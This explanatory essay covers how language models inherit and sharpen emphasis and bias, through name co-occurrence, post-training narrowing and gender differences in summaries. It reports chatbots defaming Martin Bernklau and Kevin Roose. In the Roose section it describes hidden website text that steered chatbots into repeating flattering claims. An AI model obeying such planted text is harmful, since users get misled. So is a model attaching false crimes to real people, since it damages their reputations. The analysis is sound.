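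*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) argues that harmful biases are inevitable in any language model of the current design. The arithmetic supports a limited version of this claim. As long as writers state gender for half of women physicists and 2% of men, a model that ignores the difference will predict their text less well. But the pronoun experiment shows that the bias can change when the text does. The bias comes from training a model to predict a particular collection of text, and people choose that collection. However, *The World of an Octopus* considers it infeasible to remove reporting bias from everything a model reads.

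None of these experiments counted how often a model mentions an attribute without being asked. A direct test could combine Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies with the physicist example. Researchers would give thousands of invented women and men the same range of jobs, families and prizes, but mention children in the training text for only 50% of the mothers and 2% of the fathers. After training, they would give the model fact sheets about new people and ask for profiles. If the model reproduces the pattern in its training text, it should mention children in about half of its profiles of mothers and 2% of its profiles of fathers. A wider gap would mean that the model exaggerates the pattern, and a narrower one would mean that the fact sheets partly override it. Repeating the test with the rates reversed would show whether the text alone determines if the model mentions children more often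 for mothers or for fathers.

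## Named people who become known for one story

A model may learn from millions of descriptions of women and many thousands of descriptions of physicists, but from only a few dozen texts about a particular physicist. If most of those texts concern a single event, the model will tend to associate her name with it.

Suppose a corpus contains twelve texts about Hanne Verbeek, an engineer convicted of drink-driving. Ten are news items about her trial in 1999, and two are about her bridge. The reporters were right to open with the offence, since it was the news that day. But in a model's training data, these twelve texts would pair her name with the offence five times as often as with her work. The imbalance comes from which events in her life the writers covered, even though none of them skewed their account.

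A person's name may also appear near facts about other people. For example, a reporter's byline often appears directly above an account of someone else's crime. The article doesn't say that the reporter was uninvolved, because readers know what a byline is. If the reporter is obscure, the training data contains little other text to counter a mistaken association between the reporter and the crime. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits their ability to reconstruct details unique to one of them.

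A chatbot that gives a lopsided or false account of someone may have learned it in training, or it may have searched the web when the user asked and summarised the pages it found, which is called *retrieval*. A model can also attach one person's facts to another, which is called *false attribution*. This is a factual error rather than a matter of emphasis, and it can come from either training or misreading a retrieved page.

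### Martin Bernklau and Copilot

Martin Bernklau covered trials in Tübingen, in southern Germany, for decades before he turned to arts reporting. In 2024 he entered his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how his arts articles were being received online. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, it answered that a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau had been charged with abusing children and wards and had confessed in court, ashamed and remorseful. In a German television report transcribed by alugha, he says another answer described him as a 37-year-old drug addict, escapee and hostage-taker. Copilot also described him as an undertaker who had exploited grieving women.

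When Bernklau asked whether he was really a father, Copilot replied that he was, and that it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. It also gave his address, his phone number and directions to his home.

Bernklau had committed none of these crimes. They came from cases he had reported on, and the two different ages suggest that Copilot had merged him with more than one defendant.

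In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, attributes the error to word co-occurrence. Bernklau's name had appeared for years alongside words for abuse, violence and fraud, so those became the words a model was most likely to produce after his name. Thorne says only that the articles were "presumably" in the training text, since the companies don't disclose exactly what it contains.

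Co-occurrence explains why Copilot mentioned crimes, but not why it gave Bernklau the wrong role in them. A model with the same association could have written that he covered the trial of a man who abused children. A false accusation also doesn't require such an association. Government Technology's *Did AI falsely accuse a man in Norway of a crime?* recounts that ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, that he had killed two of his children.

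The confusion may also have happened during retrieval. In the television report, the technology entrepreneur Bernd Korz says that Copilot combined results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with ChatGPT. Copilot could therefore have found Bernklau's articles when he typed his name and mistaken the author for the defendant. The ages and the remorse in court are details one would expect from a summary of particular articles, although models also invent details.

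Retrieval clearly played a part in later answers. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* describes asking Copilot who Bernklau was after German television had reported the story. Copilot answered that an AI chat system had falsely labelled him a child molester, and the search engine Perplexity gave a similar answer. Neither could have learned this in training so soon. However, Copilot's cited sources included videos about a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem. Only the fourth link led to anything by Bernklau, so the citations are a poor guide to where the answer came from.

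#### The attempts to remove the claims

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors in Tübingen rejected it, saying no real person had written the accusations. He then turned to the Bavarian data-protection authority, which contacted Microsoft. The false answers disappeared, but he said in an interview quoted by Futurism that this lasted only three days.

Later Bernklau's name seemed to be completely blocked, and in an Australian television segment on Dailymotion a reporter says that searching for it produced nothing. Thorne, however, describes an automatic response, which Microsoft had prepared by September 2024, explaining that Copilot had made a mistake and that Bernklau was not guilty. The two accounts may describe different dates or countries, and Bernklau said that things were changing daily, even hourly.

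He also consulted a lawyer, who warned him that a civil case would be very expensive and that there was no way to predict how long it would take or whether he would win. Microsoft pointed to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. In May 2026, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that his attempt at legal action had "initially failed". It did not name a court or mention any later success. The phrase may refer only to the prosecutors' refusal.

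The corrected answers replaced a factual error with a problem of emphasis. They are right that Copilot falsely called Bernklau a child molester, but a chatbot that opens with this when asked who he is still associates his name with child abuse, and leaves little room for his decades of court reporting or his arts reviews. The news reports that cleared him also gave later models more text connecting him with the accusation.

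### Kevin Roose and Sydney

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published an account of his strange conversation with Sydney, Bing's chatbot. The article went viral, many other publications discussed it, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot.

For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots' hostile answers about him. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts that these answers often began with basic facts such as his employer and what he was known for. An auditor who scored only the opening sentence might have found nothing wrong. According to RTTNews' *Do AI chatbots gossip about users*, Google's Gemini said his journalism relied on sensationalism. A version of Meta's Llama 3 accused him over several paragraphs of making Sydney feel special and then manipulating it, and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

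Roose thinks the coverage of Sydney entered the models' training text. In a passage that Longreads quotes, he writes that the models learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot and "saw me as a threat". Llama 3 had no connection to Bing and came out more than a year after the Sydney story, so shared training text is a reasonable explanation.

The explanation doesn't require any sense of threat. Dozens of publications had retold the story in their own words, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied retellings make a fact much easier for a model to recall from a name. The user who received the Llama rant had also asked for feelings about Roose ("How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?"), and Sydney was the obvious precedent. Asking "Who is Kevin Roose?" might have produced a much blander answer.

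Roose's case is closer to a problem of emphasis alone than Bernklau's, because Roose did have the conversation with Sydney and publish it. A profile could give that conversation most of the space and still be accurate in every sentence. But the hostile answers also called his work sensationalist, which is a judgement, so in Entman's terms they framed him as well as giving one episode too much prominence.

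It is impossible to tell from the screenshots how common the hostility was, because readers had a reason to send Roose rants but not bland summaries.

#### Text on his own website

Roose asked experts how to improve his reputation with chatbots, and they told him to put favourable information on sites that AI systems often use as sources. He also added coded instructions to his own website, along with white text, invisible to human visitors, asking AI models to portray him well. Within days chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless asked about it. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* quotes him as saying he couldn't rule out coincidence.

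As a test, Roose had also included a sentence in the hidden text claiming that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated the claim but labelled it humorous and untrue. This is the best evidence about causes in either case, because Roose invented the claim and ChatGPT almost certainly got it from his page.

The planted sentence shows that retrieval could change an answer in 2024, but not that retrieval had caused the hostility. If a model had learned to associate Roose with Sydney, a favourable web page might outweigh that association while the chatbot kept finding the page. Without web search, the same model might still have produced the rant. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) that once a model has memorised a piece of web text, the text is "memorialized"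 in it.

### Telling learned from retrieved emphasis

Bernklau and Roose had only the chatbots' finished answers. An auditor who can turn a chatbot's web search on and off could learn more. Suppose the auditor asks "Who is Martin Bernklau?" 100 times with search on and 100 times with it off. If the accusations appear in 60 answers with search and none without, the model produces them only with the retrieved pages. If they appear about equally often in both, the model probably learned them in training.

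To find out whether the model misreads the pages, the auditor could replace Bernklau's name in them with an invented one. If the model then attributes the defendant's crimes to the invented reporter, it is confusing the two roles, regardless of what it learned about Bernklau in training. If the mistake disappears, something it learned about his name probably contributed. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) does the reverse by attaching invented profiles to the names of real public figures, which can show when a model relies on memory instead of the text it was given.

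These tests can identify the route but not the documents behind a learned association. To find those documents, the auditor would need the training text, which is public for OLMo but was not for the models in Copilot, ChatGPT or Gemini.

### What an individual can do

The cause matters because correcting a web page can change an answer based on retrieved pages within days, whereas a model's learned associations change only when the developer changes the model. Developers have ways to correct what a whole model emphasises, but an individual usually has to start by getting the pages changed or seeking a legal remedy.

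Changing the pages apparently worked for Roose because he had a website and expert advice. The same technique would let anyone plant flattering falsehoods, and a less absurd claim than the moon orphanages might have gone unnoticed. Changing pages would have helped Bernklau less, since the articles behind the false claims about him were accurate. Thorne suggests that a permanent fix would mean removing his name from those articles. That would break his association with the crimes, but it would also erase the evidence that he was the reporter.

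#### Rights under data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, to have data erased. Google has a procedure for such requests about search results. These requests are harder to meet for chatbots, heise online explains, because a developer cannot look up a false statement inside a language model and delete it like a database entry.

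Staufer proposes treating a learned association as personal data if it links an identifiable person, a property and a value, and someone could reasonably recover it by questioning the model. The false association "Martin Bernklau, convicted of, child abuse" would be one example. Anyone who wants to remove these associations must first find out which ones the model has learned.

This definition suits a false accusation better than a skewed description. Suppose a model has learned that Verbeek is an engineer, rebuilt a bridge and has a conviction, and it always mentions the conviction first. All three links are accurate, and erasing the third would suppress a true fact instead of moving it to the end. Article 16 of the GDPR also gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, taking into account why the organisation is processing it. This right comes closer to covering emphasis, but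 if a model has learned about the bridge and mentions it last, its data is not obviously incomplete.

Regulators can put pressure on a company without settling these questions. The Bavarian authority's intervention gave Bernklau three days of relief. In a similar case, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian authority. According to heise online, OpenAI said it could filter data about a complainant, but the filter would affect all information about the person, not just the false information.

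This kind of filter is effective but very crude. Bernklau had looked himself up to see how his arts articles were doing, and a block on his name would hide those articles along with the accusations. The filter would also remove the whole description of someone whose only complaint is that a chatbot mentions one episode too early.

#### Going to court

Individuals have had little success suing over chatbots' statements. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, took the first steps towards suing OpenAI after ChatGPT described him as involved in paying bribes. He was actually the whistleblower in the scandal, according to UTS's *Test case tanks*, so his name, like Bernklau's, had appeared in text about the crime. Hood dropped the case in 2024, largely because of the cost.

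The American radio host Mark Walters took his case to judgment and lost. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and it falsely stated that Walters was accused of defrauding the group. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, writes that his claim failed on fairly conventional grounds and that the ruling left questions open about publication, reliance and the effect of disclaimers.

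German courts have since been more receptive, at least to organisations. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction forbidding xAI to spread a false statement about the association Campact through Grok's account on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. In May 2026 a Munich court went further and forbade Google to repeat certain false claims about two publishers that had appeared in its AI-written search summaries, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026*, 2026). The judges distinguished these summaries from ordinary search results and held Google responsible for their content, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

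The Munich court's reasoning would probably have helped Bernklau in a civil case, since it holds the company responsible even though no person wrote the words. But the ruling is preliminary and concerns companies, and it doesn't affect the prosecutors' reason for rejecting his criminal complaint.

Roose would have a harder time in any of these courts, because the claimants could all point to a false statement. However, BCLP's *AI and your business libel risks*, a law firm's guide to American cases, includes a category called "libel by omission", in which a chatbot's statements are true but a missing fact changes their meaning. A profile that gave Verbeek's conviction without its date might fall into this category. She would have no grounds to sue over a profile that gave the date, the fine and the bridge in that order.

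## How later training changes what gets mentioned

When someone asks a chatbot about Kevin Roose, the answer depends on the model's post-training as well as its pretraining, even if none of the post-training was about describing people.

### Sharpening

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a model for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three of the examples they print, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. They attribute such repetition partly to the people who rate answers during preference training. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may choose the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias* and describe a rating as:

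rating = true quality + α × ln(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

If α is above zero, raters favour answers to which the *base model* (the model before post-training) assigns a high probability, even when those answers are no better.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score and checked whether people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. People tended to do so, and α was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. However, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so α may partly reflect a preference for clearer writing.

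Preference training typically rewards a model for high ratings and penalises it for moving away from the base model, with a strength of β. The best solution to that trade-off is:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the quality term cancels, so training raises each base probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is called *sharpening*. Suppose the base model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With an illustrative γ of 3, the cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to 0.77 and 0.23. Setting the temperature to one third would have the same effect, but training builds the sharpening into the model. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimate doesn't give a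 value for γ.

Suppose a base model mentions Maren Holt's children in 60% of profiles and Martin's in 40%, and profiles with and without the children are equally good. After sharpening with a γ of 3, the rates would be 77% and 23%, and the gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 54.

Sharpening can also hide a skew. If the base model mentioned some other attribute for 30% of women and 10% of men, the rates would fall to 7% and 0.1%. The ratio between the two rates would be far larger, but most readers would never see the attribute mentioned for either group. Marked attributes that writers state in a minority of cases should therefore become rarer in an assistant's answers, unless something else in post-training promotes them.

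#### Which stage narrows the answers?

Models lose much of their variety before preference training begins, so typicality bias in ratings cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, which was about 70% of the total loss, and then to 10.8% after preference training.

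*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows two versions of OLMo 3 through post-training on 15 tasks, from summarising to story writing. Examples written by two other models taught "Think" to reason at length, while data from a wider range of sources taught "Instruct" to answer directly. The table shows how much the diversity of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

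| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Trial and error with rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining diversity | 38 | 34 |

The two versions ended up almost equally narrow but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues think the choice of training examples matters more than the training method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from a copy of Think that had already been through the first stage. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on example answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it.

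The narrowing affected meaning more than vocabulary. In story writing, Think's vocabulary was much more varied than the base model's, but the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An assistant could therefore write many differently worded profiles of Maren that all mention the same facts.

Models retain information about the alternatives after post-training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for a US state, the models kept answering California or Texas. But when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining corpus. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds the same mismatch and traces it to post-training.

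### Forty-eight climate topics

Diversity scores show that answers have narrowed, but not which topics have disappeared. *Narrowing the Horizon* identifies the missing topics for climate change by comparing base and post-trained models from eight families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Each model answered 64 versions of a request such as "In a sentence, describe the best concrete solution to resolve the climate crisis", 50 times per version. GPT-5 mini extracted key terms from the answers, and the researchers grouped these terms into 48 topics.

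For each topic, they estimated how post-training changed the chance p that an answer would mention it:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + effect of post-training + effect of model family + effect of prompt wording

The left-hand side is the *log-odds*. The terms for family and wording keep one unusual model or phrase from dominating the result.

After post-training, models gave more prominence to renewable energy and energy efficiency, and less to nuclear energy, alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches such as collective action. The largest effect, for renewable energy in large post-trained models, was 3.8 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a mention by about 45. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, this would raise the figure to 83%, and a starting rate of 50% would rise to 98%. *Narrowing the Horizon* describes the topic as almost 50 times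 more likely to appear, which is impossible if base models already mention it more than about 2% of the time. For nuclear energy, the effect was about −2, which would reduce a rate of 20% to about 3%.

The effects were often stronger in the larger post-trained models, which had 27 to 80 billion parameters. But all the base models had roughly 7 to 12 billion, so the difference could be due to size, post-training, or both. Separating the two effects would require testing large base models too.

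The prompts also differed, with assistants receiving a direct request and base models having to continue a sentence beginning "If I had to describe". Some of the measured change may come from this difference. The word "concrete" caused another problem when the post-trained OLMo 3, asked for the best concrete solution to survive climate change, recommended a building made of reinforced concrete. The base version had proposed changing the economic system.

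Four newer assistants, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, mostly followed the same pattern, often more strongly. But they mentioned nuclear energy much more than the earlier assistants did, so post-training does not necessarily make models mention it less.

*Narrowing the Horizon* interprets the climate results as a preference for technical fixes over political change. A second experiment, on poverty and homelessness, fits that interpretation less well. Large post-trained models were more likely than base models to mention retraining workers (log-odds of 2.4), but they were also more likely to mention universal basic income (3.3), which is hard to call a technical fix. They were less likely to mention reforming landlord law (−3.1) or pensions (−3.3).

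#### From topics to people

These results don't predict which facts about a person an assistant will promote. A model asked for climate solutions can choose any it likes, whereas a model summarising Maren's fact sheet has five attributes to work with. The method carries over more easily. An auditor could give the fact sheets for Maren and Martin to the base and post-trained versions of a model and estimate:

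log-odds of mentioning the children = baseline + post-training + woman + (post-training × woman)

The last term shows whether post-training changes the difference between women and men. If it is zero, post-training may change how often the model mentions children, but it changes the odds by the same factor for both. In the sharpening example, where rates of 60% and 40% became 77% and 23%, the term would be 1.6. To avoid the problem with the climate prompts, both versions should receive the same text, perhaps a few finished fact sheets and profiles followed by a new fact sheet.

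### Invented workers

Most comparisons of how base models and assistants describe people measure which attributes a model gives to characters it invents. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten assistants for stories about characters in 106 occupations. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while only five occupations had a similar majority of men. Yet the ranking of occupations from most female to most male matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched US employment figures.

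Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible for the large number of women among main characters. They cite GPT-2 XL, which was built before post-training was common and made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL was also trained on older text, and much less of it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak made a better comparison in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) by testing one model, OLMo 3, at four stages of training. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker would be a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after trial and error with rewards. If the base model made half the workers in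 an occupation women, the later stages would make 70%, 73% and 76% of them women. The increase over the base model is clear, but the uncertainty ranges for the three later stages overlap heavily.

In nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked, OLMo 3's base model already portrayed a larger share of workers as women than in the employment figures. Post-training therefore increased an existing tendency, and Chen and colleagues' comparison with GPT-2 XL probably overstates its effect. The base model had also been through midtraining, so even its tendency may not come entirely from ordinary web text.

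Sharpening alone doesn't explain the rise in women across occupations that Gadhia and colleagues report, because it should make mostly male occupations more male. They also couldn't explain the rise by counting words in the example answers, where female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. After every later stage of training, they were less varied, because post-training added much more variety to the stories about men than to those about women. This is closer to a difference in emphasis, since less varied stories give readers fewer kinds of facts about women, but the difference in variety does not show which facts those are.

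The added variety seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who found large losses of variety in the same family of models. The prompts may explain the difference, because Gadhia and colleagues asked the assistants to cover a worker's skills, background, ambitions, daily life and challenges, but gave the base model only the opening of a first-person story.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on how much expertise they showed when prompts mentioned people's demographics and occupations. Post-training generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of demographic groups largely the same.

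Assistants can also give some marked attributes to many of the people they invent and never use others. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), 29% of the people GPT-4o invented were non-binary, while none of the models tested invented any Muslims or Jews. Sharpening could remove small religious groups, but it would probably remove non-binary people too. The study did not test base models, so it cannot show whether post-training produced either result.

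### Choosing missing persons to cover

American news organisations have long given more attention to missing white women than to other missing people, a pattern the journalist Gwen Ifill named "missing white woman syndrome". Long, McCray and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, found that assistants did nearly the opposite on race, although a model that simply inherited the emphasis of news text should follow the news pattern.

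The researchers told eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to act as a newspaper's assignment editor in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. Each model was given 20 invented missing-person cases and chose a fixed number, such as two or five, for in-depth reporting. The researchers assigned race and gender to the cases at random, so the circumstances of the disappearances could not explain a consistent preference for one race or gender.

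When race was stated, seven of the eight models chose Black people more often than white people, with GPT-4o doing so at a ratio of about two to one. The eighth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the two groups almost equally often. When the lists also included Latino and Asian people, the models usually chose Black people most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian people. About 60% of the people chosen were women, so the models did favour women, as the news media do.

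The racial preference largely disappeared when only names indicated race, although GPT-4o and Mistral Large still chose Black people somewhat more often. The preference returned when a racial label accompanied the name.

This experiment is about which people receive attention, not which of their attributes a text emphasises. It is still relevant to inheritance because a single stated attribute changed the models' choices in a direction we would not expect from news coverage.

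#### Did post-training cause it?

Long and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias may have overcorrected. They also offer two explanations that don't require post-training: the pretraining text includes much recent discussion of racial disparities, and the models may associate being Black or Latino with greater vulnerability.

The result for names may mean that the models did not infer race from them, especially since Long and colleagues left out names that people associate with the most disadvantaged backgrounds. But *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that names such as DeShawn and Jake activated the idea of race inside a post-trained Llama 3 model, much more strongly than in its base version. So a model may recognise what a name suggests without this affecting its choice of news stories.

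Sun and colleagues also show that post-training can reduce or increase biased answers, depending on how a question raises race. When they asked Llama 3 directly whether "black" was related to things like guilt and weapons, the rate of biased answers fell from 50% in the base model to 8% after post-training. When they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with such words, the rate rose from 64% to 91%, where 50% would mean no preference. The post-trained model may have treated "black" and "white" as colours, since explicitly referring to colour gave almost the same result, 94%. Using names instead of "black" and "white" gave a rate of 39%.

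To test the post-training explanation, researchers could give the same list of cases to the base and post-trained versions of one model. They could end the list with "The editor chose case number" and compare the probabilities of the possible next numbers. They would then swap the racial labels between cases and repeat the test. If the base version favoured white people or had no preference, and the post-trained version favoured Black people, post-training must have introduced the preference. If both versions favoured Black people, the preference came at least partly from earlier training.

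The size of the base model's preference would also matter. In a simple choice between two people, sharpening with a γ of 3 would turn a preference of 1.26 to 1 into one of 2 to 1. GPT-4o's strong preference could therefore come from sharpening a mild one, without any deliberate correction. Testing OLMo 3 after each training stage would show when the preference grew, and retraining without particular examples or ratings could show why.

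Instructions may matter as well. In the 2025 paper, Long and colleagues report that different instructions produced nearly identical choices. In their poster on newer models, they compared prompts based on equal treatment, social justice and journalistic principles, and report that the prompts did affect the level of bias, though the preference for Black people remained in most models.

### Companies' written rules

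Some developers publish the behaviour they aim for. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and notes that what counts as private depends on context. It also lists selective emphasis as one way a model might improperly steer a user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

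These rules cover some problems of emphasis. An assistant that described Hanne Verbeek only as a convicted drink-driver could break the rule against false impressions even if every word were true. A profile that opened with her conviction and then described her bridge would be harder to judge, because the rules don't specify an order for facts about a person, and a conviction reported in the newspapers is not clearly private.

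OpenAI also asks its models to treat similar cases similarly. Choosing Black missing persons over white ones in otherwise identical cases would break that rule, so if post-training caused the preference, it was probably a side effect. The rule should also apply to Maren and Martin Holt, but a model usually writes Maren's profile without access to the one it wrote for Martin.

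## What models keep and drop when summarising a person

A model that turns Maren Holt's fact sheet into a hospital profile is summarising a document. Summaries give a cleaner test of emphasis than most other kinds of writing, because the document supplies the facts. Suppose a model reads two sets of medical notes that differ only in the patient's gender, and mentions dementia only in the man's summary. Both sets record the dementia, so the difference comes from what the model selected.

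The test works only if the documents match, so researchers usually give the model a counterfactual pair, made by swapping the name and pronouns in a single document.

### Swapped names in the news

The early studies used news articles. Steen and Markert gave their altered newswire articles to seven models: four versions of the purpose-built summarisers BART and Pegasus, and three sizes of Llama 2. A person's gender made almost no difference to whether the summary included them. All seven models had inclusion scores between 0.00 and 0.04, where 0 means no difference.

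Summarisers sometimes name people who aren't in the article, either invented or brought in from elsewhere. Between 81% and 94% of these additions were men, depending on the model. Many were public figures from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. One BART model wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. In one case it called a woman the first female executive of her company, a detail that was not in the article. The pattern was rare, but it shows a model adding a marked attribute on its own.

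Steen and Markert also checked whether the rest of the content differed. They masked names and pronouns, then tested whether each summary was more similar to summaries of the same article with people of the same gender or with people of the other gender. If the content were unrelated to gender, guessing the gender from this similarity would be right half the time. It was right up to 62% of the time for BART and no more than 55% for Llama 2. So something in BART's summaries varied with gender, although their automatic quality ratings did not differ.

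News may be an easy case because reporters put the most important facts first. A model can write a decent summary by keeping the opening sentences, so gender has little chance to affect what it keeps. Steen and Markert warn that bias might appear where selecting the content is harder.

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, replaced Donald Trump with Joe Biden, Barack Obama or George W. Bush in 157,648 articles, and replaced Biden with the other three in another 85,952. Of the four summarisers they tested, the three that wrote their own sentences named Trump less often than the other presidents in otherwise identical articles, and used the word "administration" less often with him. Most of the models associated Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. Summaries differed most when the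 article was mainly about the politician.

The paper reports the direction and statistical significance of these differences but not their size, and with this many articles even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. Trump and Biden also differ in party, career and almost everything else a model has read about them, so swapping their names shows that a model's summary depends on who the person is, but not which attributes matter.

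### Care records from a London council

Social workers' notes about one person can span decades, and care services in Britain and the United States have begun using models to condense them. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested what such summaries leave out. The source texts were 200- to 500-word descriptions of older people's care needs that social workers for a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. The people described were 82.5 years old on average.

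Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence and records that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and punctuation of the remaining texts and rewrote each one for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". A program discarded any pair whose sentences differed in length, not counting gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

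Four models summarised both versions: BART and T5, from 2019, and small versions of Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion), from 2024. Each model worked at five length limits and once without a limit, producing 3,702 summaries of men and 3,702 of women. Rickman then counted words from four lists in the summaries. The table gives the totals for Gemma and Llama 3.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
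|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgements | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used significantly more words about physical health, mental health and appearance for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any word list or for any single word.

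The wording differed too. Gemma wrote "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, usually about a medical history. It wrote "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for a woman. "Despite" went the other way, with 753 uses for women and 478 for men, because Gemma often described women as managing well despite their impairments. These are parts of its summaries of the same records:

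| Version about a man | Version about a woman |
|---|---|
| "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "currently underweight" | "ongoing issues with inadequate food intake" |
| "receiving care under the Mental Health Act" | "managed by her Specialist Clinical Nurse" |
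| "a disabled individual" | "a wheelchair user" |

Rickman chose these pairs to illustrate the pattern, and not all of them put the woman at a disadvantage. "Wheelchair user" is more informative to a care manager than "disabled individual". But in the second pair, the man's summary names three illnesses, while the woman's refers to "health complications" without naming any. A fact-checker would accept that phrase because it is true.

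BART, one of the older models, ended one woman's summary with a sentence about her "unwise decisions" that it left out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect how a care worker sees someone.

#### Omission or invention?

When only the man's summary contains a diagnosis, the model may have dropped it from the woman's or made it up for the man. Rickman searched every record and summary for 54 medical terms. Across all four models, there were about 1.6 million chances for a summary to include a term absent from the record. This happened 18 times, 11 of them in summaries of women.

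Gemma invented too little to explain a gap of 674 physical-health words, so it must mostly have left things out of women's summaries. The check covers diagnoses but not descriptions, so it cannot show whether a record supports "complex" or "independent". Some of the paired sentences also look hard to reconcile. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man was "unable to receive chemotherapy" and that chemotherapy was "not recommended" for the woman, which are different medical situations.

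#### How large is the difference?

Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health words, 8.1% more mental-health words and 9.9% more appearance words for men than for women. A typical summary contained 4.1 physical-health words for a man and 3.9 for a woman, a difference of one word in every five or six summaries. The word "complex" appeared 4.5 times per hundred summaries of men and 2.8 times per hundred of women.

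These averages are small, but they don't show how the missing words are distributed. Gemma would lose about the same number of words by dropping one from each of 674 summaries as by replacing a list of three illnesses with "health complications" in about 220 of them. Few readers would notice the first kind of loss, but the second would leave a care manager knowing much less about the women described. The paired examples show that the second kind happens, but not how often.

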